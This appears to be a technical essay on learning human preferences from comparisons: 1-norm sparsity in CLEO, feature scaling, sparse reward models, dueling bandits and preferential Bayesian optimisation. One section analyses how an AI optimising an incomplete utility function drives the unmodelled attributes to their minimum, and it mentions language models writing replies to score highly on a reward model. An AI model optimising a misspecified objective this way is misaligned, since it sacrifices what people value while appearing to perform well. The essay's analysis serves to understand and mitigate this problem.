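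When both weights are positive, every point whose first weight exceeds its second by at least 1 has the corner (1, 0) as its nearest point in the diamond. A disc has no corners, so the nearest point in it lies on an axis only if the original point was already on that axis. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) likewise explains that the 1-norm is called "sparsity-inducing" because the kinks of its shape lie at sparse points. With three weights, the shape has eight faces. Points at its corners have one non-zero weight, and points along its edges have two.

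### CLEO's learning problem

Campigotto and colleagues build the 1-norm into the ranking support vector machine. After each answer, CLEO solves

minimise ‖w‖₁ + C (ξ₁² + ξ₂² + … + ξₙ²)

subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i

where dᵢ is a difference vector and ξᵢ is the slack, as before. This differs from Joachims's version in two ways. The 1-norm replaces the squared penalty on the weights, and the slack is now squared. Squaring makes small shortfalls cheap and large ones expensive, so a slack of 3 costs nine times as much as a slack of 1. One careless answer about two very different houses can therefore have a large influence.

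Suppose the buyer has made one comparison. The house she picked has a garden and the other doesn't, and it is also half a kilometre nearer to a park. If the features are the garden and nearness to the park in kilometres, the difference vector is (1, 0.5). With C at 5, the program minimises

|w₁| + |w₂| + 5(1 − w₁ − 0.5w₂)²

A unit of weight on the garden reduces the slack by 1, while a unit on the park reduces it by only 0.5 and adds the same penalty. The program therefore puts all the weight on the garden. It stops at 0.9, where a little more weight would raise the penalty on weights as much as it lowers the penalty on slack, so the solution is (0.9, 0). If the program penalises w₁² + w₂² instead, the solution is about (0.69, 0.34), whose weights are in the same proportion as the entries of the difference vector.

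The result is sparse, but one answer is hardly evidence that she doesn't care about parks. The program set the weight on parks to zero only because a weight on the garden explains her choice with a smaller penalty.

Now suppose the house she picked has a garden and a garage and the other has neither, so the difference vector is (1, 1). Both features reduce the slack equally, and the program has to minimise

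|w₁| + |w₂| + 5(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

The two weights should now add up to 0.9, but every non-negative split gives the same objective value, including (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45). Which one the program returns depends on its algorithm. The squared penalty has a single solution here, about (0.45, 0.45).

Ties like this are common in CLEO because its features are all true or false, so a difference vector contains only −1, 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the houses in the buyer's first comparison differed in 2,350 features, and any one of them, with the right sign, would explain her choice equally well. More answers help only if they separate the features. Suppose she next picks a house with a garden over one without, and neither has a garage. The solution for both answers is (0.95, 0), which is no longer arbitrary. But if every house with a garden also has a garage, her answers can never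 show which one she wants.

Features that nearly always vary together also make the selection unstable. A difference vector of (1, 0.99) puts all the weight on the first feature, and (0.99, 1) puts it all on the second. The two functions predict almost the same answers for pairs like these, but they assign different utilities to a house with a garden and no garage.

One remedy is the elastic net, which *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) defines as the 1-norm plus a multiple of the squared penalty. Adding ½(w₁² + w₂²) to CLEO's problem gives weights of (0.43, 0.43) for the garden and garage, and (0.82, 0) for the garden and park. The program then keeps both features when they are tied and can still remove one that explains less. Keeping both may be wrong, since the buyer may want only the garden, but the result no longer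 depends on the algorithm.

Bach and colleagues describe another extension, which removes features in groups. For CLEO, a programmer could group together all the conditions that mention the same attribute. The penalty would then tend to remove whole attributes, such as garages, instead of scattered combinations. This would suit CLEO well, because Campigotto and colleagues want to learn which attributes matter to the buyer as well as which conditions.

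### The likelihood version and the strength of the penalty

The 1-norm also works with the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. For Bradley–Terry, Yao and colleagues minimise the average logistic loss plus the penalty, which with the noise level set to 1 is

(1/n) × the sum over all answers of ln(1 + e^(−w · dᵢ)) + λ‖w‖₁

For the single comparison between the houses with difference vector (1, 0.5), setting λ to 0.1 gives weights of (2.20, 0) and a 90% chance that she would pick the same house again. The estimate is finite even though her only answer is perfectly consistent.

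A weight stays at zero as long as moving it in either direction would reduce the average loss at a rate no greater than λ. When all the weights are zero, this rate is half the average of the feature's entries in the difference vectors. Suppose that in 20 comparisons, only the preferred house had a garden 12 times, and only the rejected house had one 3 times. The average entry is (12 − 3)/20 = 0.45, so the rate is 0.225, and the garden can be the first feature to receive a weight only if λ is below 0.225. For true-or-false features, the rate is never above 0.5, so a λ of 0.5 or more sets every weight to zero regardless of the buyer's choices.

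Strengthening the penalty usually removes more features, though *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* shows that it occasionally restores one. In CLEO's version, a smaller C means a relatively stronger penalty. For the comparison that gave (0.9, 0), lowering C from 5 to 1 reduces the garden's weight to 0.5, and a C of 0.5 or less reduces it to zero.

CLEO starts with C at 1 and then chooses it by cross-validation. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) also uses a 1-norm penalty to learn from comparisons. After every five rounds of questions, its program uses cross-validation again to choose the penalty's strength from 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001.

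Cross-validation is imprecise with only a few dozen answers. It also measures only how well the model predicts, and an irrelevant feature with a small weight may hardly affect the predictions. The penalty strength that predicts best may therefore keep features the buyer doesn't care about.

Theory offers a rule that doesn't require holding back any answers. Yao and colleagues prove their guarantees for a λ proportional to

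√((ln(2m) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where m is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Even a feature the buyer ignores will appear slightly useful by luck, and λ has to be large enough to cancel this. The effect of luck on an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many answers allow half the penalty. More features give luck more chances, but the logarithm keeps the increase small. Going from 40 features to 10,700 raises λ by only about a third when δ is 5%.

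The rule is a better guide to how λ should change than to its actual size. With 10,700 features, 40 answers and δ at 5%, the formula behind Yao and colleagues' stronger guarantee gives a λ above 1, which would set every weight to zero. They acknowledge that the best choice in practice is unclear. When they tried different values of λ with 100 features, the best one did fall roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For their tests on language-model data with only the final layer trained, they set λ to 0.5/√n, which would be about 0.08 for 40 answers.

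### Putting features on a common scale

A change of units alters the size of the learned weights under the squared penalty, and under the 1-norm it can also change which features have nonzero weights. In the comparison between the garden and the park, measuring nearness in kilometres gave a difference vector of (1, 0.5) and weights of (0.9, 0). Measuring it in hundreds of metres changes the vector to (1, 5) and the weights to about (0, 0.2). The program now drops the garden and keeps the park, even though the houses and the buyer's answer are the same.

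Rescaling the features first doesn't fully solve this, because which features the lasso selects depends on how they are rescaled. Larsson and Wallin tried two methods on four real datasets, dividing each feature by its standard deviation or by its largest absolute value, and the lasso selected different features. In one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under the first method all had zero weight under the second.

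True-or-false features seem to avoid the problem because they all run from 0 to 1. But Larsson and Wallin show that the 1-norm shrinks lopsided ones more. If a share q of the cases have the feature, then in the simplest case, with unrelated features and no noise, the penalty reduces its weight by

λ / (n q(1 − q))

as long as the weight doesn't reach zero first. A feature that is true in 2% of cases loses about 13 times as much as one that is true in half of them. Dividing by the standard deviation cuts this ratio to 3.6, and dividing by the variance, which is q(1 − q), removes it. The disadvantage is that the estimated weights of rare features then vary more from one sample to another.

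Larsson and Wallin studied measured outcomes, but the same imbalance should arise in comparisons, where the penalty's effect depends on how often the two options differ in a feature. For randomly chosen pairs, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of options that have the feature. This matters for CLEO because combinations of conditions are rarer than the individual conditions. If three unrelated conditions are each true of half the houses, all three are true of only one house in eight, and the penalty shrinks the combination's weight about 2.3 times as much as the weight of a single condition. CLEO's penalty may therefore favour simple conditions over combinations even when the buyer cares equally about both.

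### Sparse priors

In Bayesian terms, the 1-norm penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. With this prior, the weights with the highest posterior density are the ones that minimise the penalised loss, so many of them are exactly zero. But the prior gives no probability to any single value, including zero, so if a program samples from the posterior instead of taking its peak, practically none of the sampled weights will be zero.

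A spike-and-slab prior solves this by giving each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero and spreading the remaining probability over other values. The agent in the earlier example used a simple prior of this kind when it thought the buyer was equally likely to give gardens a weight of 4 or a weight of zero.

Such a prior handles the tie between the garden and the garage better than the 1-norm does. Suppose each independently has a 10% chance of mattering to the buyer, and has a weight of 2 if it matters. In ten comparisons, she always picks the house with both over the house with neither. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that neither feature matters falls from 81% to about 1%. There is now an 85% chance that exactly one matters, with the garden and the garage equally likely, and a 14% chance that both do. The agent can tell from these probabilities that it should next ask about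 a house with a garden and no garage. The 1-norm's solution of (0.9, 0) doesn't show this uncertainty.

The disadvantage is the amount of computation. Each feature's weight may or may not be zero, so 10,700 features have 2^10,700 possible combinations of zero and nonzero weights. The program can't sum over all of them and has to use sampling or some other approximation, while the 1-norm requires solving only one convex problem.

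It is hard to say how much a sparse prior would help in practice. Teso and colleagues found that their method was much faster than three Bayesian methods and needed fewer questions when most true weights were zero. But as they point out, none of the three was designed for sparse weights, so the comparison doesn't show that the 1-norm is better than a sparse prior.

### Why CLEO has to list its features

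CLEO's choice of penalty also rules out kernels, the measures of similarity that can stand in for a list of features. For CLEO's combinations, a kernel would be easy to calculate. If two houses both satisfy the same s simple conditions, the number of features they share is

s + s(s − 1)/2 + s(s − 1)(s − 2)/6

For the two houses with 10 conditions in common, this gives 175, and the program doesn't have to check all 10,700 features.

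But the usual kernel method works only when the learned weights are a weighted sum of the difference vectors. In the example with the difference vector (1, 0.5), the squared penalty gave weights that were a multiple of that vector, but the 1-norm gave (0.9, 0), which is not a multiple of it. The program has to compare the features one by one to decide which to keep, so it needs the full list of features.

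Campigotto and colleagues accept this drawback because they expect the list to stay manageable when a person is answering the questions. In an earlier version of CLEO, which learned from scores, they used a kernel and found signs that the kernel gave worse recommendations when the utility function was very sparse. A kernel would also leave CLEO's solver without an explicit formula, so the solver couldn't use the techniques that make its search for the best house efficient.

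For larger problems, they suggest selecting features in stages, which can be done with the working-set methods that Bach and colleagues describe. The program fits weights to a small set of features, then checks whether adding any other feature would reduce the loss faster than it would increase the penalty. If so, it adds that feature and fits again. Once no such feature remains, the solution is the same as if the program had used the whole list from the start. The program still has to check every feature, but it fits weights only for the few in the current set.

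## Whether human utilities are sparse, and what a wrong zero costs

A 1-norm penalty sets most weights to zero whether or not the buyer is indifferent to those features. She has to answer far fewer questions as a result if she cares about only a few things. But if she cares about more, some of the zeros are wrong, and a program that designs a house for her may sacrifice things she wants.

It is reasonable to expect a person's utility to be sparse. Yao and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses a smartphone mainly for its price, camera and interface, and hardly considers the country of manufacture. Campigotto and colleagues point out that a catalogue has to suit many customers, so any one customer will ignore much of it. Sparsity is even more plausible when combinations count as features. A buyer who cared about all 40 of CLEO's simple conditions, but about no combination of them,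 would have 40 non-zero weights out of 10,700, or 0.4%.

But a few dozen answers would probably not be enough to determine even 40 weights, so Campigotto and colleagues have to assume that the buyer cares about far fewer features. They draw on psychology to support this assumption.

### What Miller measured

Campigotto and colleagues cite psychological research for the claim that people can't handle more than 7 ± 2 factors at once. The figure comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which is mostly about how many levels of a stimulus, such as pitch, people can reliably identify and how many items they can hold in short-term memory.

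Miller reviewed experiments in which people had to identify a single stimulus with nothing to compare it with. Listeners never confused the tones when there were two or three possible ones, rarely did when there were four, and often did when there were five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to tell six pitches apart. The limit was about five levels of loudness, four levels of saltiness and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line. Miller's seven is therefore roughly the number of levels of one attribute that people can identify reliably, not the number of attributes they can weigh.

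His evidence on that question supports CLEO less. In one experiment the tones varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated each tone on all six. Their answers conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 tones. That is 1.2 bits per attribute, about half what listeners managed for pitch alone, so they judged each attribute less accurately but did judge all six. Miller suspected a limit of about ten attributes but said he had no objective evidence for it.

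The paper also discusses short-term memory, which holds about seven items for many kinds of material. Miller calls it a fundamental mistake to treat this as the same limit, and he ends by suspecting that all the sevens are a coincidence. More recent estimates are lower. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites about four chunks, or meaningful groups of items, and notes that the number varies with the material, from around eight digits to one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks when they couldn't rehearse them silently.

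Even if a buyer could consider only three things at once, she could value many more. A single chunk such as "a good neighbourhood" can cover low crime, quiet streets and decent schools. She can also consider different factors in different comparisons. If she weighs price, garden and crime for one pair of houses, and price, noise and the kindergarten for the next, her utility function needs five weights. She may also care about things she never thinks to ask about, such as lead pipes.

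Limits on attention are better evidence about how a buyer answers than about her utility. They make it plausible that a short list of weights will predict most of her choices, which is often enough for a program to find her favourite house. Campigotto and colleagues' most demanding simulated buyers exceed the limit, caring about 15 simple conditions combined into nine features. Miller's experiments better support CLEO's use of comparisons instead of scores, because he lists relative judgements first among the ways around the limit on identifying levels.

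### How many comparisons sparsity could save

If the buyer's utility function is sparse, the potential saving is large. Yao and colleagues measure it using the average squared error in the learned utility gaps, over the pairs that the person compared. With d features and n comparisons, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of order d/n. If only k of the weights are non-zero, it falls to order

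(k/n) · ln(d/k)

The learner still has to estimate k weights, and the logarithm accounts for the extra comparisons needed to find out which weights are nonzero. Each answer can rule out a large share of the possible sets of features, so the number of extra comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of sets. For nine features out of 10,700, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ possible sets, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 71.

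Searching every subset achieves this rate but takes far too long. For the 1-norm penalty, Yao and colleagues prove a slow rate that holds for any set of pairs and a fast rate that requires a further condition. The table applies the formulas to CLEO's 10,700 features, for a buyer who cares about nine of them:

| Method | Order of the error | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible without sparsity | d/n | 107,000 |
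| Searching every subset | (k/n) ln(d/k) | 637 |
| 1-norm, fast rate | (k/n) ln d | 835 |
| 1-norm, slow rate | √((k/n) ln d) | 8,350 |

These figures leave out the constants, which are large. Suppose the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1, and no utility gap is greater than 1. A learner that set every weight to zero would have an error of at most 1. With the constant that Yao and colleagues prove for searching every subset, and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error falls below 1 only after more than 80,000 comparisons. The theorem is good evidence that sparsity makes the number of comparisons grow much more slowly with the number of features, but it doesn't show that 637 answers are enough for an estate agent, let alone the few dozen that CLEO is intended to need.

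The slow-rate bound depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so it also covers a buyer who has many small weights and no zeros. But halving the error takes four times as many comparisons at the slow rate, compared with twice as many at the fast rate.

The fast rate needs a restricted eigenvalue condition. For any change to the weights that falls mainly on k features or fewer, the average squared change in the utility gaps must be at least half the sum of the squared changes in the weights. A large change of this kind therefore can't leave the gaps almost unchanged. The condition fails if every house has either both a garden and a garage or neither, because the program can then move weight from one feature to the other without changing any gap.

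CLEO's features would have trouble meeting it even without such ties. For true-or-false features, the condition implies that the two houses must differ in each feature in at least half of the comparisons. A combination of three unrelated conditions, each true of half the houses, differs in only about 22% of random pairs. Rescaling the features can fix this, but it makes the difference vectors longer. If all 10,700 features meet the requirement, the vectors' typical length is at least 73, while Yao and colleagues treat the maximum length as a fixed constant. Under Bradley–Terry, the other constants in their bound get exponentially worse as that length grows, unless the weights shrink to compensate.

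### Better predictions with fewer weights

Yao and colleagues first tested the penalty on simulated people with 100 features, whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. It gave a smaller error than plain maximum likelihood, especially with few non-zero weights and few comparisons. The simulated weights were sparse by construction, so this confirms that the method works when the sparsity assumption is true.

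They then trained reward models on two sets of real comparisons. The replies in one set, rm-static, came from machines, and people wrote those in the other, SHP. When they trained the whole network, they applied the penalty only to its final layer. They report a gain in accuracy of 0.9% for the two smaller models on rm-static, from a curve fitted to all their runs. The averages for the best penalty strength are similar:

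| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, 1-norm | SHP, no penalty | SHP, 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the penalty. Yao and colleagues tried 13 strengths and report whichever had the highest accuracy, so some of the advantage must be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because on rm-static the penalised versions of the two smaller models did better over a wide range of strengths.

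The gain was larger when they froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the final layer, which has 2,048 weights. Here they set the penalty's strength by a formula instead of choosing the best value, and accuracy rose by at least 3%. The penalty kept 4.5% of the weights on rm-static with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. On SHP it kept 4.2% and 7.2%.

The 1-norm could improve predictions just by keeping the weights small, so the results don't support the conclusion that people judge replies by about a hundred things. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, usually nothing stops the weights from growing unless the model has a penalty, and almost any method that limits them could help. A squared penalty also limits them, without setting any to zero, but Yao and colleagues didn't compare the 1-norm with a well-tuned squared penalty. They did use weight decay, which has a similar effect, but only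 at one fixed setting.

The share of weights kept also depends on the penalty. As the number of comparisons grows from 800 to 3,200, the paper's formula halves the penalty, and the number of weights kept on rm-static rises from about 92 to 154. If the method had found the features that people care about, this number should level off as the data grow. It may do so later, but these two points don't show it. They don't show that people's values are dense either, because a weaker penalty also lets in features that match people's choices only by chance.

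### Sparse in which features?

A utility function can be sparse with one list of features and dense with another. Suppose a buyer gives gardens a weight of 2 and doesn't care about parks. Let g be 1 if there is a garden and p be 1 if there is a park nearby, and replace these features with their sum and difference. Her utility is then

2g = (g + p) + (g − p)

so she now has two non-zero weights instead of one. For a buyer who values gardens and parks equally, the change works the other way, because g + p is a single feature on the new list. Neither buyer's preferences have changed. A programmer could even make the utility itself a feature, and then every utility function would have exactly one non-zero weight.

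For houses, we can at least say which list is natural. A network's internal features are just numbers that its training happened to produce, and mixing them as just described, with a matching change to the final weights, would leave every reward the same. When the whole network is trained, a penalty on the final layer also shifts more of the combining into earlier layers. Having few nonzero weights at the end may then mean only that each feature combines many considerations.

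A useful check would be to randomly rotate the 2,048 frozen features and refit the final layer. If the 1-norm penalty helped just as much, its benefit would come from keeping the weights small, not from finding the features that matter. A squared penalty gives the same predictions after any rotation, which is another reason to include it in the comparison.

The same problem limits how readable a sparse reward model can be. A buyer can check nine weights attached to features such as gardens and crime rates, and object if one is wrong. A list of 92 weights attached to unnamed numbers is shorter than a list of 2,048 but hardly easier to correct. A readable model needs features that people understand as well as a penalty that keeps few of them. If developers list the features by hand, they must again decide in advance what might matter.

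### What an optimiser does with a missing feature

A wrong zero may do little harm when a program only predicts answers, but it becomes dangerous when the program can change the options. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world in which a person cares about several attributes, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together. A machine is given a utility function that covers only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that function's value.

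If this process converges, every attribute missing from the function ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the function includes, and so raise the function's value.

In their example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement might first move to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible utility, 20. Someone who checked the results at this point would think the system was working well. But it then continues to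 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility falls to 14.1.

In this example the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising any incomplete function eventually lowers utility without limit if two conditions hold. The first is that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to each attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the second condition.

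A small example shows how different a weight of zero can be from a weight that is merely too small. A buyer has €100,000 to divide between a kitchen and soundproofing. Her utility is 0.9 times the logarithm of what she spends on the kitchen plus 0.1 times the logarithm of what she spends on soundproofing, so the best plan is to spend €90,000 and €10,000. A program that has learned the wrong weights, still adding up to 1, divides the money differently:

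| Learned weight for soundproofing | Spent on soundproofing | As bad for her as losing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | €10,000 | nothing |
| 0.02 | €2,000 | 8% of the budget |
| 0.001 | €100 | 31% of the budget |
| 0 | €0 | all of it |

With a fifth of the correct weight, the program still makes a tolerable plan. The logarithm exaggerates the result in the last row, since few people would find a house without soundproofing worthless, but any utility function in which the first few euros matter most will show the same pattern. This is a reason to prefer a squared penalty, which only shrinks small weights, to the 1-norm penalty, which turns them into zeros. A squared penalty can still lead to a bad plan, because the small weight may have the wrong sign.

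The theorem applies less directly to an estate agent with a fixed list of houses. No seller will remove the soundproofing because the program leaves it out, so the buyer can lose no more than the difference in utility between houses already on the market. If the missing feature is either true or false and adds its weight to utility, as in CLEO, the loss from that feature is at most its weight. Leaving out a feature she doesn't care about doesn't reduce her utility. The risk is greatest when the program creates the options itself, as when CLEO designs a house within a budget or a language model writes replies to score highly on a reward model.

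One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the machine to hold every missing attribute at its current level. Any gain in the function is then a real gain, provided the function is correct for the remaining attributes at those levels. A house designer could start from an ordinary house and let the program change only the attributes with non-zero weights. They acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant.

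The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the function. In the most favourable version, the machine adjusts only two attributes at a time, the one where an extra unit of resources would add most to utility and the one where it would add least. If returns diminish smoothly, repeating this leads to the best possible state. A very sparse function can therefore be safe to optimise for a short time, as long as the person replaces it when circumstances change. But to do this she has to know which attributes currently matter most to her, which is what the learner was supposed to estimate.

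### Finding the wrong zeros

CLEO guards against wrong zeros by giving random values to attributes that its learned function ignores. This works better the more the buyer cares about the attribute. Suppose the houses in each question are otherwise equally good, and cycling paths are worth 2 units of utility to a Bradley–Terry buyer. When only one house has the paths, she will pick it 88% of the time. In 20 questions, about ten pairs will differ in cycling paths, and she will pick the house with them in about nine, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If the paths are worth only 0.5, she will pick that house 62% of the time, or about six times in ten, which could easily happen by chance.

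The defence is also weakest where the theorem predicts the most harm. It did not cover most attributes in the housing task, including many that affect the price. Those are the attributes a program could cut to pay for something else.

Another approach is to ask people which features matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask a person to compare two options overall and on each feature, and to describe which features influenced her choice. They assume that any feature she didn't mention was irrelevant. If she prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, she should still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights. The program adds these swapped pairs to the training data with the same answer. If she mentions two of six features, one real comparison can produce up to 15 artificial ones.

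Peng and colleagues tested this on simulated people choosing mushrooms, where one, three or all six features affected utility. When the simulated people answered perfectly, the full method learned an accurate utility function from fewer comparisons than the usual method, and the advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. The full method also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 picked out the relevant features from real people's descriptions of what to look for.

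They then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and gave each person 30 mushroom questions. The full method again learned faster, especially with sparse functions. People who had to compare every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who made ordinary comparisons. Peng and colleagues found no significant increase in time or frustration for people who made ordinary comparisons and also described the important features. This is surprising, because describing the features is extra work. With 12 people in each group, it is weak evidence that the extra questions add no time or frustration.

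A bigger limitation is that the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. Peng and colleagues gave them scoring rules and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they knew exactly which features had a weight of zero. The study shows that people can pass on this information once they have it, but a house buyer probably couldn't list everything that matters to her, which was one of the original reasons for asking for comparisons.

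If the buyer leaves out a feature that matters to her, the method can make a wrong zero worse. Suppose two houses differ slightly in crime rate, and she mentions only the price and the garden. The program creates artificial answers in which she ignores the difference in crime. Peng and colleagues swap only the values in the pair she saw, so these answers may well be right for such a small difference. But the learned function has a single weight for crime, so pushing it towards zero also makes crime count for less when the program judges a house in a dangerous area.

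It would be safer to use her list only to protect features. The program could exempt the features she names from the 1-norm penalty and draw no conclusion from the ones she leaves out. Before settling on a design, it could also show her what it has cut to save money. She may never have thought of soundproofing as something she wanted, but she can easily say whether she minds losing it to pay for a larger kitchen.

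## Whether accuracy near the best options is enough

Suppose a buyer is choosing among ten houses with utilities of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The ten houses form 45 pairs. One learned function ranks them perfectly except that it swaps the top two, so it predicts 44 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 98%, and still recommends the wrong house. Another puts the best house first and the other nine in reverse order. It is right only about the nine pairs that include the best house, or 20%, but its recommendation is perfect. If the best house then sells, the functions change places:

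| Learned ranking | Pairs predicted correctly | Regret now | Regret once the best house has sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swapped | 44 of 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Best first, other nine reversed | 9 of 45 | 0 | 8 |

For a single choice from a fixed list, a learned utility function leads to the best choice as long as it ranks the best option first, even if its utilities are inaccurate. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this fact to bound regret, the utility lost by choosing a worse option. The proof treats cases where the top two options are close in utility separately from cases where they are far apart. When they are close, the runner-up is easy to mistake for the best option, but choosing it loses little utility.

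A buyer who needs one house today should therefore prefer the second function, even though it is inaccurate overall. Several methods are designed to estimate the top options accurately with few questions by asking mostly about options that might be the best.

### Dueling bandits

A bandit problem is named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, doesn't know which pays best, and has to find out while playing. In the dueling version, the gambler picks two machines each round and learns only which did better. The same problem arises when a search engine tests several ranking methods on live users, who get bad results whenever it tries a bad method.

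In dueling bandits, regret includes the loss from the comparisons themselves. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) defines the regret of one comparison as the average shortfall of the two options, where an option's shortfall is the chance that the best option beats it, minus ½. If the best option beats A 70% of the time and B 60% of the time, comparing A with B has a regret of (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, while comparing the best option with itself has a regret of zero.

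Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, proposed a widely used method that is optimistic about whatever it hasn't tested much:

1. For every pair, the program calculates an optimistic estimate of each option's chance of winning. This is the share of comparisons it has won so far plus √(α ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds, n is the number of times the two have met, and α is a constant.
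2. It looks for options whose optimistic estimate is at least ½ against every rival, and picks one of them as the candidate.
3. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic chance of beating the candidate.
4. It compares the two, updates the counts and starts again.

Suppose α is 0.51 and B has won 3 of its 10 meetings with A by round 30. The optimistic estimate of B's chance of beating A is 0.30 + 0.42 = 0.72, so B may still be the best. If B has won 30 of 100 meetings by round 300, the estimate is 0.47, which is below 0.5, so B is no longer a candidate. Zoghi and colleagues prove that total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

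According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), any reliable method needs at least about ln T / d comparisons over T rounds to rule out an option by comparing it with a better one, where d measures how far the option's chance of winning is from ½. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 19 comparisons for an option that wins 10% of the time and about 340 for one that wins 40%. The evidence has to come from comparisons with better options. A house that loses to a good one can't be the best, but beating a bad one proves almost nothing. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for programs that can also ask for scores.

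These methods also need a best option to find. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) notes that there may be no option that beats all the others, in which case the program needs another definition of "best", such as the option that beats the most rivals.

The larger difficulty for a house buyer is the number of questions. The standard methods learn about each option separately, so their total regret grows in proportion to the number of options (*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, 2012). In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), González, Dai and colleagues ran a bandit method called Sparring on a grid of roughly 1,000 settings with simulated answers, and it had almost converged after 4,000 comparisons. No buyer will answer that many questions, though a website can collect that many answers in an hour.

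### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

The remedy is to use each answer to estimate the utility of similar options as well. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does this with a Gaussian process, the prior over utility functions described earlier. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh used it in their 2007 tool for digital artists. The program estimates the utility of every setting, and the next question is about the one with the greatest expected improvement over the current best.

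Suppose the best house so far has a utility of about 6. House P has an expected utility of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and house Q has an expected utility of 4 with a standard deviation of 3. P's expected improvement is 0.04 and Q's is 0.45, so the program asks about Q. Q is probably worse than P, but it has a much higher chance of having a utility far above 6.

González and colleagues consider this rule too greedy, since it looks only one question ahead and can keep returning to the same area. Their own method models the chance that one option beats another, and repeats these steps for each question:

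1. The program fits the model to all the comparisons so far.
2. It draws one plausible set of winning chances at random from the posterior, and picks the option that would win most often on average against all the others.
3. It picks as opponent the option whose chance of beating the first is the most uncertain.
4. The person compares the two, and the program adds the answer to the data.

The random draw in step 2 is called Thompson sampling. Early on, the draws differ widely, so the program asks about many different kinds of options. As answers accumulate, the draws become more similar, and the program asks mostly about the options that seem best. After the last question, it recommends the option with the highest average chance of winning.

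Step 3 avoids the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal, which can favour a pair of identical options even though the person would choose between them at random. González and colleagues look for pairs where the probability that the person prefers one option to the other is uncertain, and each answer reduces that uncertainty.

This method found a good setting in 200 comparisons on the grid where Sparring took 4,000. González and colleagues also compared several rules on four standard test functions, with 200 simulated answers each, and theirs did best throughout. A rule that only explored did reasonably well in one dimension but worse in two, because there was more space to cover. A rule based on expected improvement tended to exploit too much. The older method from Brochu's 2010 thesis did poorly, though perhaps not only because it was greedy. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga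 prove in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) that comparisons make the posterior lopsided, so the symmetric bell curve of the Laplace approximation usually fits it very badly. If a program's estimate of its uncertainty is wrong, it will choose the wrong comparisons whichever rule it uses.

### Asking only what separates the candidates

A robot is collecting food for someone and has time for only four steps. It doesn't know what she likes, but it can ask her to rate foods. An apple, a cherry, a pear and some corn are nearby, and only two routes could be the best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

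This is the opening example of Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. The options here are policies, meaning rules that tell a robot what to do in each situation, and the method, IDRL, works as follows:

1. The program draws several plausible reward functions from its posterior and finds the best policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
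2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in total reward is the most uncertain.
3. It asks the question expected to tell it most about that difference.
4. It updates the posterior, refreshes the candidates from time to time, and repeats.

Step 3 concerns only the difference between the two totals, so learning how much she likes cherries would make both totals more certain without changing the choice.

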